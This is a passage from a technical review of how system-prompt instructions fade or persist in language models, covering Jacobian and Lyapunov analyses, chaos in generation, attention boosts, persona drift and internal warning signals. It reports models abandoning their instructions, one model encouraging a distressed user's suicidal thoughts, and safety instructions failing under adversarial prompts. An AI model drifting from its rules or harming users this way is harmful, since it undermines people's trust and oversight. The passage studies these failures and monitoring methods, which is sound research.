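| Chance of compliance | With the rule | Rule deleted, same transcript | Never had the rule | Direct effect | Effect through text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in French | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
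| Never reveal an address | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |

A decay rate from a shared continuation describes only the instruction's direct effect. For the French rule, it could make the instruction look expired when nearly every reply still follows it. It also can't show whether the text is sustaining compliance or a violation. The prompt's measured influence will be close to zero when a page of French keeps a model in French, and also when a transcript full of green investments makes a model buy more of them whatever the system prompt says.

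The address rule is different because it leaves almost no trace in the text. Until someone asks for an address, a model with the rule and a model without it can write the same conversation, so the model can't recover the rule from the transcript. When the request comes, compliance depends on what the model can still retrieve from the prompt. A shared continuation is then a good test, as long as it measures the difference at the request instead of averaging over thousands of tokens where the rule is irrelevant.

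Some evidence fits this contrast. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), agents debugged a web application under eight formatting rules, which they read from a file in the second turn. Three rules required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Between turns 5 and 16, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 73% to 33%, but it included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B showed no such decline.

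One possible reason is that each incident number in the transcript gives the next response an example to copy, whereas the absence of bullet points is a much weaker cue. Gamage instead attributes the decline to the dilution of attention, and the results for Mistral Large 3 fit either explanation. The bullet-point ban also applies often, because almost any long technical answer lends itself to a list. Once the model has written one, the transcript contains an example of the violation, which encourages more of them.

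## When does the linear approximation fail?

A Jacobian accurately predicts how a difference between two runs will change only if the difference is small. Replacing "answer in French" with "answer in English" creates a large difference between the runs, so the prediction can be wrong even about whether the difference persists.

The linear approximation can fail in the one-number network x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), which has two stable points. In a run that starts at 0.5, the product of the Jacobians over the first four steps is 0.0100, so the approximation predicts that a small change to the starting value will shrink to about 1% of its original size.

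| Other run starts at | Starting difference | Predicted after four steps | Actual after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.91 |

In the last row, the prediction is about 190 times too small because the second run settles at the other stable point. The Jacobians along the first run describe only the dynamics near that run, so they can't reveal that the other point exists.

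### Testing the prediction with two prompts

To find out whether swapping an instruction is too large a change, we can compare the predicted difference with the real one. In a recurrent model, the procedure described earlier for following one instruction does this. In a transformer, later tokens read the prompt directly, so the test has to start from the prompt's embeddings:

1. Write two instructions with the same number of tokens, with embeddings E_A and E_B, and put the same continuation after both.
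2. Define a mixture of the two, E(s) = E_A + s(E_B − E_A), which is the first prompt at s = 0 and the second at s = 1.
3. Compute the derivative of every later hidden state with respect to s at s = 0. One Jacobian-vector product gives this derivative for the whole text, and it is the predicted difference.
4. Run the model on both prompts and subtract the hidden states to get the actual difference.
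5. Compare the lengths of the two differences, and the angle between them, at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

Deleting an instruction also changes the position of every later token, so a test of the instruction's effect should replace it with a neutral sentence of equal length.

The linear prediction could get the size of the difference wrong and still be useful. If the predicted difference is half the actual one at every distance, it still gives the right decay rate. If the ratio of predicted to actual difference changes with distance, the persistence horizon will be wrong. If the predicted and actual differences point in unrelated directions, any match in their lengths is a coincidence.

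Repeating the test at intermediate values of s would show how large the change can be before the approximation fails. It would also give an exact formula for the actual difference, which equals the derivative averaged over all s from 0 to 1. Computing this average requires many passes over the whole text, so it can't replace running the model, but it can show which part of the change causes the error.

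None of the studies described so far applied this test to two real instructions. Xiang chose prompt pairs to check a related prediction, that a larger difference between two prompts makes the offset larger without changing how fast it fades. A linear response would produce this pattern, but the dilution of attention could too, so comparing fading rates can't replace the test.

### How small is small enough?

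*Chaos in reason* provides the best evidence of a linear response in a trained language model. A small change to one token's embedding caused a nearly proportional difference in the middle layers. The difference scaled as the size of the change raised to a fitted power of 0.993 ± 0.007, and a linear response has a power of exactly 1. At the fitted power, a change ten times larger produces a difference 9.8 times larger.

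However, these changes were far smaller than the change from replacing a word. In the paper's generation experiments, the change to the prompt's embeddings had a length of 0.00035 or 0.0004. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, calculated that the two most distant token embeddings in a smaller model of the same family are 1.21 apart, about 3,000 times the length of those changes. The researchers avoided changes large enough to alter the first generated token because the experiment would then just compare two unrelated prompts, which is the comparison we need for an instruction.

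A change can also be too small. *Chaos in reason* used 16-bit arithmetic, which represents numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.0005. Below a certain starting size, the measured difference stopped shrinking and stayed at about that level.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal et al., 2026) found the same limit in Llama-3.1-8B with 32-bit arithmetic. Perturbations of size 0.1 grew most in the running model along the directions that the Jacobian stretches most. At 10⁻¹⁰, rounding errors dominated, and perturbations grew by similar amounts even along directions where the Jacobian predicted very different stretching. When the researchers changed the input in still finer steps, most steps left the final hidden state exactly the same, while a few made it jump.

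Estimating a Jacobian-vector product by nudging the state and rerunning the model can fail if the nudge is too small, because the measured change may be only rounding error. In Jones's 64-bit calculations, nudges smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁶ made the estimate worse. Automatic differentiation avoids this problem because it doesn't use a nudge.

### A latent difference and a sudden jump

The linear approximation failed during generation. *Chaos in reason* ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on prompts such as a request for a technical review of interstellar propulsion, and compared each run with one whose prompt embeddings differed slightly. The program always picked the most likely token (greedy decoding), so there was no randomness in the choice of tokens.

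In about 90% of the pairs, both runs produced identical tokens at first and differed only in their hidden states. This latent difference sometimes shrank, which gave a negative finite-time exponent. Then the runs produced different tokens at one position, and the distance between their hidden states rose quickly to its maximum.

The jump happens because greedy decoding depends only on which token has the highest score. If the top token leads by 0.01, a change that lowers its score by 0.005 relative to the runner-up doesn't affect the choice, but one that lowers it by 0.02 reverses it. The derivative of the chosen token is therefore zero everywhere except at a tie, where it doesn't exist.

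When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can determine which one the model ranks first. Islam and colleagues adjusted the input for "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens were almost level. They then varied the input over a grid with steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and the leading token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points. Rounding may also have contributed to the token changes in *Chaos in reason*, whose perturbations were close to the limit of 16-bit precision.

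An exponential curve fits such jumps poorly, so the paper proposes another measure, the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens generated until the two runs first produce different tokens. A shorter time means greater sensitivity, and the measure doesn't assume exponential growth.

The first-divergence time records when a difference first appears in the text, while the persistence horizon records when its influence ends. Two conflicting instructions may produce different first words, which gives a first-divergence time of zero even if their influence lasts for the whole conversation. If both runs are given the same continuation, the last position where they would have chosen different tokens could serve as a persistence horizon for greedy decoding.

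### Is this chaos?

*Chaos in reason* argues that the model shows the main signs of chaos. Tiny changes to the prompt led to different texts, while the hidden states stayed within bounds. The pattern was similar under several distance measures and when the researchers compared sentence embeddings instead of hidden states. Plots of when the hidden states returned close to earlier values resembled those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. In the last layer, the states also appeared to lie on a structure with far fewer dimensions than the hidden state.

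A disturbance can shrink at first even in a chaotic system. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) simulated a chaotic model of a turbulent fluid and disturbed it at very small scales. Viscosity first reduced the disturbance by several orders of magnitude. The disturbance then grew exponentially once it had turned towards the fastest-growing direction.

The jump is harder to reconcile with the usual definition, which requires very small differences to grow at a steady exponential rate. Here the large separation came after the runs' input text had begun to differ. With greedy decoding, a small enough change alters no token in a finite run, so the input text stays the same and this separation does not occur. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot robustly estimate the largest exponent because tokens are discrete. Their generation results also come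 from a single small model.

Lasting separation is also weak evidence of chaos, because a model never goes back to correct a token it has written. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, inserted a wrong token into text that three Pythia models were generating. The difference persisted in all 32 trials with each model, as it would whether or not the model was chaotic.

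Changing the size of the perturbation could help settle the question. If differences grow by 1% per token, making the starting difference ten times smaller delays the separation by about 230 tokens, whatever the original size. But if the difference stays about the same size until a near tie occurs, the wait should be about ten times longer, because only ties ten times closer can then be reversed. An average wait of 1,000 tokens would become 10,000 instead of 1,230. *Chaos in reason* covered only a twofold range of sizes in its main runs. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic prevents the use of much smaller perturbations, but higher precision would allow a wider range.

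So the evidence supports sensitivity to small changes, but it doesn't provide an exponent that could forecast when two runs will separate.

### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Jones studied a loop that feeds a soft token back into the model instead of choosing a single token. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, the soft token is 0.6 times the embedding of "yes" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "no". Greedy decoding would feed back the embedding of "yes". If the probability of "yes" falls to 0.59, the soft token changes slightly, but greedy decoding still feeds back the same embedding.

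In general, the next input is

F(x) = Σ p(w) e(w)

where x is the current soft token, p(w) is the probability of token w, and e(w) is its embedding. When the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the derivative is

DF = (1/T) × C × J

Here T is the temperature and J is the Jacobian from the soft token to the model's final hidden state. C is the covariance of the token embeddings, weighted by token probability. It is large when the probability is spread across tokens with different embeddings, and close to zero when one token has almost all of it.

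This formula also shows how the jumps of greedy decoding arise. With two tokens, C/T is proportional to p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of either one:

| Temperature | Scores tied | Scores 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |

As the temperature falls, the loop approaches greedy decoding. The derivative approaches zero except where the most likely tokens are tied, and there it grows without limit. Its average over a text is therefore a poor guide to what will happen at the next near tie.

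Jones found both repeating and chaotic behaviour in models from three families, depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector added to the hidden states to steer the model. In one chaotic case, with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest exponent was 0.091 per step, so small differences grew tenfold about every 25 steps. Yet the most probable token kept repeating the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 steps.

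The text can stay the same because many different states have the same most probable token. In this example, the soft tokens fell into seven separate groups, one for each position in the cycle, and the loop visited them in a fixed order. The soft tokens kept varying within each group, but never enough to change which token was most probable. At the last position, the probability of the leading token varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating. A small difference between two runs would grow until it was as wide as a group and then stop growing, without changing the sequence of most probable tokens.

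Jones found 182 chaotic settings along the line of temperatures that included this case, and in 65 of them the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps. The text stayed the same in these 65 settings despite a positive exponent, whereas in *Chaos in reason* the text later changed even though the exponent was at first negative. The sign of the exponent therefore does not reliably predict whether two runs will produce different text.

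When the feedback is continuous, however, the exponent can predict how fast runs separate. Jones ran the same loops twice and changed only how the computer grouped them into batches, which changes the rounding. The two runs moved apart by more than 1% in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, and the median time they took to do so was 0.91 times the time calculated from the exponent. The runs stayed together in 182 of 192 periodic loops.

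These exponents measure how a difference in the soft token changes while the prompt acts on every step. They do not give a persistence horizon for an instruction, because the prompt is fixed and the soft token always comes directly after it, so the distance between them never grows. Jones also does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic.

### The time over which one measures

Even in this smooth loop, a short measurement could mislead. Jones labelled settings as chaotic based on 300 steps of measurement, then ran 384 of them for 100,000 steps. In 65 of these runs, the loop settled into a repeating cycle after 600 to 97,500 steps.

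Single steps are even less reliable. In one stable eight-step cycle, every step stretched differences in some direction, by factors from 1.2 to 21, but later steps compressed what earlier ones had stretched, so every difference shrank over the whole cycle. A finite-time exponent describes the text over which it was measured, and extending it to the rest of a conversation requires evidence that the rate stays constant.

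### What the distance leaves out

The measured rate also depends on how one defines the distance between two hidden states. An ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the same for every norm (a measure of a vector's length), but Valadão and colleagues point out that growth rates for finite differences can depend on the norm.

*Chaos in reason* mainly used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It ignores length, so the distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is zero. For small angles, it is also proportional to the square of the angle. If the angle halves every 100 tokens, the cosine distance halves every 50, and its fitted exponent is twice as large. A half-life measured with cosine distance therefore shouldn't be compared directly with one measured from the length of the difference.

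The choice of measure can even change the shape of the curve. For the same pair of runs, some of the paper's measures showed a gradual separation, while others showed a sudden step at the first differing token. Averaging over sentences also made the separation look smoother.

A further problem is that a large difference in the hidden states may have almost no effect on the next token. To measure the effect on the output, we can use the change in each token's score, Δz(w). For small changes at a temperature of 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is approximately

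½ Σ p(w) (Δz(w) − m)²

where m is the average change in score, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect, and changes to very improbable tokens hardly count.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and an instruction raises the score of one by 0.2. If each token had a probability of 0.5 without the instruction, the divergence is about 0.005. If one had a probability of 0.999, the divergence is about 0.00002, which is 250 times smaller. The same difference in scores can therefore matter at one token and be irrelevant at the next.

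This output-based measure shouldn't replace the hidden-state distance entirely, because part of a difference between hidden states may have no effect on the output now but change it later. For example, a rule about customer addresses has no effect until someone asks for an address. A difference is irrelevant only if no later question could make it affect the output, and a finite set of questions can't establish that.

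### Measuring growth at a finite size

The finite-size Lyapunov exponent drops the requirement that differences be extremely small. Instead of asking how fast a tiny difference grows, we choose a size δ and measure how long a difference takes to grow from δ to rδ, where r is a factor such as 2. Valadão and colleagues define the exponent as

λ(δ) = ln r / τ(δ)

where τ(δ) is the average time over many trials. As δ approaches zero, λ(δ) approaches the ordinary exponent. At larger sizes, it describes differences that a Jacobian can't.

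In turbulence, the ordinary exponent reflects the smallest and fastest eddies, so relying on it makes forecasts seem to fail sooner than they do. Larger errors grow much more slowly, and the finite-size exponent falls roughly as 1/δ², where δ is the size of the error. Weather forecasters care about these larger errors, just as we care about differences as large as a whole instruction.

For a fading instruction, we would measure the time a difference takes to shrink by a factor r and give the exponent a minus sign. Suppose a prompt offset has size 1 at token 100 and then follows a power law with a = 0.6, a typical value in Xiang's measurements:

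| Offset falls from | Tokens needed | Finite-size exponent per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.5 | 217 | −0.0032 |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 690 | −0.0010 |
| 0.25 to 0.125 | 2,192 | −0.0003 |

The ordinary exponent for this decay is zero, so the finite-size exponent is more informative, but it wouldn't be a fixed property of the model. Under the same power law, an offset of size 10 at token 100 shrinks to size 1 only at about token 4,640, and then takes about another 10,000 tokens to halve. An offset of size 1 can therefore have an exponent of −0.0032 or −0.00007, depending on its distance from the prompt. A finite-size exponent for a transformer would mean little without that distance.

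No one appears to have published a measurement of this exponent in a language model. Islam and colleagues measured how the response depends on the size of a change, but they followed the change from the input to later layers rather than from token to token. Vera Zúñiga came closer by starting with a change to a single token, the smallest possible change to a text.

That experiment arranges tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaces each one with a new token, which a model generates based on the neighbouring tokens. Two rings start out identical except for one token and use the same random numbers, so any later difference must come from that token. The exponent is the rate at which the number of differing tokens grows. In Pythia-410M, it rose from −0.02 after 256 training steps to 0.18 at the end of training.

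The measure was much less useful for comparing models. The exponent varied by only 0.05 across ten models, and their ranking changed with the random seed. Changing the number of neighbours and the temperature moved the exponent between 0.12 and 0.80. The ring also differs from ordinary generation because it keeps rewriting old tokens. Any new exponent for instructions would need the same check, comparing how much it varies across measurement settings on one model with how much it varies across models at fixed settings.

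### Measuring the size of a basin

If an instruction persists by determining which attractor the model settles into, a growth rate may be less useful than the size of that attractor's basin, which is the set of states that lead to it. One could disturb the model's state many times and count how often it returns to the same attractor, or search for the smallest disturbance that sends it to a different one.

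In Jones's experiments with the soft-token loop, 498 of 512 runs from different starting points approached the same chaotic attractor at one setting, and the other 14 reached a separate four-step cycle. These counts give a rough estimate of the two basins' relative sizes among the starting points used. At another setting, Jones proved that two repeating cycles coexist and that each attracts every state close enough to it. The proof covers only neighbourhoods with radii of about 10⁻²⁰⁵ and 10⁻²¹¹, which are far too small to guarantee anything in practice, though the real basins may be much larger.

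For a deployed model, the disturbances could be passages of unrelated or conflicting text, and researchers could measure how often the model still follows its instruction afterwards. "Return" would need a careful definition because, as Farid points out, the full context keeps growing, so only the recent text can return to a previous pattern. The disturbance also stays in the context, where the model can read it again later. A basin estimate would therefore have to be reported with the length and content of the disturbance and how long the model was observed afterwards.

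## Do internal measurements predict when a model stops following an instruction?

Researchers have proposed several measurements of a model's attention or hidden states as warnings that it will stop behaving as intended. In a fair test, researchers set the warning threshold on one group of conversations, then apply it to new conversations before the model fails.

The test also needs a baseline. If 80% of conversations end in a violation, someone who always predicts a violation is right 80% of the time without measuring anything inside the model. A guess based on how long the conversation has run might do better, so we first need to know how compliance changes over a conversation.

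### How compliance changes over a conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test a round, they replaced one copy's message with a preset question and had the other copy answer it. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The test questions did not stay in the conversation, so testing one round couldn't affect the next.

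The system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. Over 200 conversations with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, a model from 2023, average compliance fell significantly within the eight rounds. The copy under test also gradually began to follow the other copy's system prompt. It had never seen that prompt, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the other copy's messages.

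Some newer models drift less. Most of the 2025 models that Menon and colleagues tested as stock traders showed little or no drift until they took over another model's transcript. But drift hasn't disappeared. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four language models that couldn't see the persona's instructions rated how strongly the latest messages showed 18 ADHD symptoms.

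Repeating the whole persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38% compared with no intervention, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method reduced it by 87%, using a monitoring model that compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short instruction to correct whatever had changed. Some of this advantage may come from aiming the correction at the same 18 symptoms that the ratings measured.

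The experiment also compared conversations where the first two interventions came on a fixed schedule with conversations where they came only after the ratings showed drift. The researchers found no evidence that waiting for drift worked better. An internal measurement could still help time interventions if it predicted drift before any appeared in the text.

### Does drift settle at a fixed level?

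Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. At each turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 after the same conversation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one task, a model had to write three formal bullet points while a user pressed harder and harder for a casual style. Over eight turns, the running average of the divergence settled near 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.0 for Llama-3.1-70B. In another task, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, and reminders of the customer's goal lowered the divergence.

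To estimate the level at which drift settles, they fitted the change in the divergence D from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b D(t) + noise

If b is negative, divergence tends to move toward −a/b, which the paper calls the equilibrium. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

A negative b is weak evidence that anything pulls the divergence back. If the divergence were 15 plus independent noise at each turn, it might run 17, 13, 16, 14. The changes would be −4, +3 and −2, and the fit would give a negative b even though no turn affects the next. Eight turns are also too few to distinguish a divergence that has settled from one that is still rising slowly.

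Even a real pull towards an equilibrium wouldn't mean that the instruction lasts. If b were −0.5, the distance from the equilibrium would halve every turn, an exponent of −0.69 per turn. But the equilibrium is the drifted level, so this exponent measures how quickly the model settles into drift. How well the model then complies depends on that level. Divergence from GPT-4.1 measures compliance only indirectly, because two models can follow the same instruction in very different words.

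### Attention to the prompt

Attention is an obvious possible warning sign because a transformer can read its system prompt only through attention. Li and colleagues added up the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens in 12 conversations. The total stayed roughly constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Evenly spread attention would decline smoothly with every token, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it.

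Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified transformer, in which the chatbot's own text stays within the narrow range of directions that the system prompt's hidden states occupy, while the user's text adds new directions. They measured attention in a single head of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but their behavioural results came from the 70-billion-parameter version. They note that the measurement shows only that falling attention and drift occur together.

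They then tested whether more attention to the prompt would reduce drift. Their method, split-softmax, changes the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 25% becomes 50%, and a share of 4% becomes 20%. The boost is therefore proportionally largest when the prompt receives very little attention.

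To compare methods fairly, the study matched them by how much accuracy the model lost on a general knowledge test. At the same loss, split-softmax kept the model at least as compliant as repeating the system prompt, though split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better late.

Xiang's experiment with the instruction "answer only in French" gives further causal evidence. Xiang applied the boost described earlier, which raises the prompt's attention scores by more as the text gets longer. At a strength of 0.5, this raised the share of 2,048-token samples written entirely in French from 31% to 94% in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, boosts of various kinds raised the share from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

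In the larger model, a constant boost with the same average strength worked as well as the growing one. The growing boost has the shape needed to offset dilution, the spreading of attention over more and more tokens. If dilution determined when the model abandoned French, we might expect the growing boost to work better late in the text. But the comparison isn't very sensitive, because the growing boost is logarithmic and so rises slowly. For a 30-token prompt, it averages about 1.65 over the 2,048 tokens and rises only from about 1.4 to 2.1 in the last three quarters of the text.

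A test with conversations gave a similar result. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a story over eight turns while the user asked in English for each new chapter. Without a boost, 25 of 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. Two growing boosts raised the number to 27 and 29, and two constant boosts with the same averages raised it to 27 and 28. Xiang treats these differences as trends because there were so few conversations.

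As a side effect, the boost raised the share of replies whose second half discussed the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69% when the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write a single reply of fixed length. Much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended.

These experiments show that attention to an instruction affects whether a model follows it, but not that the decline in attention determines when the model stops. Xiang tracked a model through training and found that the attention weight is also an unreliable measure of what the model takes from the prompt.

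### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that shows how closely a chat model is keeping to its usual assistant persona. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

1. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different system prompts.
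2. They discarded the answers in which the model didn't take on the character, then averaged the hidden states over the remaining answers for each character.
3. They averaged the hidden states for the same questions when the model answered as itself.
4. They subtracted the average over all the characters from the model's own average. The result is the assistant axis.

The dot product of a reply's hidden states with this axis is high when the model resembles its usual persona and low when it resembles another character. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end over several turns and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

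Interventions show that the hidden states' position along the axis affects the models' behavior. Pushing the states away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt other identities. Keeping the states within a normal range along the axis reduced harmful and bizarre replies without reducing the models' capabilities.

Lu and colleagues report that deviations along the axis predict persona drift. But in the conversation with the distressed user, each value is an average over the tokens of a turn, so it is measured from a reply the model has already written. These values would forecast a failure only if the value at one turn predicted behaviour at a later turn, and did so better than the text up to the earlier turn.

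The assistant persona also comes from training, whereas the instructions studied here come from the context. If a system prompt tells a model to play a pirate, a move towards the assistant end of the axis means the model is abandoning the instruction. The same value can therefore indicate compliance with one system prompt and failure with another. One solution would be to build a separate axis for each instruction from the difference in average hidden states with and without it, which is a prompt offset averaged over many texts.

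### A formula for the tipping point

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) derives a formula for how much desirable text a model will write before it switches to undesirable text. Desirable output is represented by a vector B and undesirable output by a vector D. Each is the average hidden state of six example phrases, such as statements that the Earth is round (for B) or flat (for D). A third vector, c, is an attention-weighted average of the conversation so far. The model produces whichever kind of output has the larger dot product with c.

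Every piece of desirable text adds another copy of B to the average. This can push the model towards D if B·D is larger than B·B, which is possible when D is the longer vector. In that case, the number of desirable pieces before the switch is

n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) e^(P·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number, or zero if the result is negative. The sum runs over the items P in the conversation so far, and T is a fixed scale. The numerator is the conversation's total pull towards desirable output. The denominator is the extra pull towards undesirable output from each new copy of B.

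Their example uses B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and T = 1. The conversation contains A = (0.4, −0.3) twice and some other content C twice. If C is (0.2, 0.2), which favours D, the formula gives 0.14, so the switch comes after one desirable piece. If C is (−0.2, −0.2), the formula gives 3.3, so the switch comes after four.

They tested the formula on six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, using questions such as whether the Earth is flat. It correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13 of the 18, or 72%. A method with a 72% success rate would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time, so the formula's advantage could easily be luck. Their significance test gives a p-value of 0.0003, but it leaves out two borderline cases and compares the formula with a coin flip.

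In a later paper, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters, and the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases. They again used a 50% baseline, which is too easy to beat if most switches are immediate. None of the questions came with a rule that the model had to keep following, so the tests concern a model's tendency to say false or harmful things rather than its loss of an instruction.

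They also tracked the quantity c·D − c·B through the 12-billion-parameter model's layers. For the flat-Earth question, it was negative in the first layers, where a negative value favours the desirable answer, and then grew to 405 times its early size. For a neutral question about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold. This growth happens while the model computes a single token, so it doesn't show when in a conversation the model will switch.

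Johnson and Huo tested the theory on conversations by analysing 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. A reply was more likely to be undesirable if more of the earlier conversation was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7) or if the user's last message was undesirable (2.7). Conversation length had almost no separate effect (1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17). Johnson and Huo had posted their predictions eleven months before these data became public, so they couldn't have fitted the predictions to the data.

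However, every variable in this analysis comes from labels on the text, so it doesn't test whether hidden states predict anything. Its findings fit the view that generated text carries behaviour forward, as in the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found. The analysis may also understate the effect of length. If undesirable content builds up in longer conversations, length could raise the risk through that content, and adjusting for the content would hide this effect.

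### Attention entropy as a stand-in for a Lyapunov exponent

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, use an estimated Lyapunov exponent to decide when to intervene in a model's reasoning. The failures they study are mistakes in long tasks, mainly mathematical solutions. In their theory, each reasoning step multiplies earlier errors by e^λ and adds new noise with variance σ². The reasoning fails once the total variance reaches a tolerance Ψ, which happens after about

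N = (1/2λ) ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

steps. If Ψ is 100 times σ², an exponent of 0.1 gives about 16 steps and an exponent of 0.2 gives about 10. A larger positive exponent shortens the horizon because it amplifies errors. For the trace of an instruction, a more negative exponent shortens the horizon because it erases the trace faster.

The researchers consider it too expensive to compute λ from Jacobians. Instead, they estimate it from the entropy of the attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers:

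estimated λ = −2.5 + 0.85 × entropy

The estimate becomes positive when the entropy exceeds 2.94, which is the entropy of attention spread evenly over about 19 tokens.

To find the two constants, they ran Llama-3-70B on 100 mathematics problems and marked by hand the first step where the reasoning went wrong. They labelled earlier steps stable and later ones unstable, then fitted a classifier to separate the two by entropy. The estimate is therefore a rescaled classifier of reasoning errors. Interpreting it as a Lyapunov exponent assumes that differences between nearby states shrink before the first mistake and grow after it, but the calibration doesn't measure these differences.

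The calibration may also confound instability with length. In each solution, the unstable steps come after the stable ones, and entropy tends to rise as the text gets longer, since attention spread evenly over n tokens has entropy ln n. The classifier could therefore do well just by detecting late steps, so a natural baseline would be a rule based only on the number of tokens.

Their method, Halo, adds up the estimates as the model reasons. When the total reaches a threshold, the model summarises its verified progress and starts again from the summary. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Halo raised the success rate from 12.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 42.7%, while the best competing method reached 40.2%. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, Halo raised the rate from 18.2% to 76.4%, while the best competing method reached 65.8%.

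These gains don't show that the estimate predicts failure, because a clean summary might help at almost any point. *Limited Reasoning Space* also reports that, across seven kinds of problem, Halo intervened at about the same steps where ordinary reasoning tended to fail. This compares the distributions of interventions and failures, so it doesn't show that Halo's interventions predicted which solutions would fail. The distributions could also match if interventions and failures both come later in longer problems.

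### Sudden failures in individual conversations

A small exploratory experiment with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct suggests that, in individual conversations, the model stops following an instruction suddenly. In 14 dialogues the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't", and in 12 it had to follow safety instructions under adversarial prompts. It broke its instructions in 21 of the 26 dialogues, and in 20 of those it did so abruptly, most often around turn 10.

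Every safety dialogue failed, so only the 14 contraction dialogues, nine of which failed, could be used to test whether hidden states distinguish failures from successes. Predictions from two of the model's 80 layers were correct for 12 of the 14 dialogues (85.7%), while always predicting failure would be correct for nine. Searching the 3,160 possible pairs of layers could find a good pair by chance. At turn 5, before most of the failures, predictions were correct for 10 dialogues (71.4%), only one more than always predicting failure.

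The hidden states of failed dialogues also formed tighter clusters than those of compliant ones. This could mean that failure is an attractor, but dialogues in which a model breaks the same rule contain similar text, which would make their hidden states similar anyway.

The experiment found no rise in the variance of the hidden states before failure. We would expect a rise if the instruction were an attractor that was losing its stability. In the one-number network described earlier, small random noise makes the state fluctuate around its stable point with a variance of

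(variance of the noise) / (1 − r²)

where r is the factor by which a small difference shrinks at each step. The fluctuations have 1.03 times the variance of the noise when the exponent is −1.8 and 2.0 times when it is −0.34. As the exponent approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. The slow recovery that causes this rise is called critical slowing down, and researchers in many fields use it as a warning sign of tipping points.

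The missing rise is weak evidence against such a loss of stability, because the experiment recorded hidden states only every five turns. For a failure at turn 10, the only earlier snapshot is from turn 5.

### How a gradual decline can cause a sudden failure

Li and colleagues found a gradual decline in average compliance, while the Llama-3.1 dialogues mostly failed suddenly. A smoothly fading instruction can produce both. Suppose the model has to choose between a token that follows the instruction and a rival that breaks it. Without the instruction, the rival's logit is higher by 1. The instruction adds

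4 × (t/100)^(−0.6)

to the compliant token's logit, where t is the number of tokens since the instruction. The power of −0.6 is typical of the fading that Xiang measured in hidden states, but an instruction's effect on the logits may fade differently. The table shows how often the model complies when the program samples at a temperature of 1:

| Tokens since the instruction | Added to the compliant logit | Compliance if the rival leads by 1 | Compliance if the rival leads by 2 |
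|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.00 | 95% | 88% |
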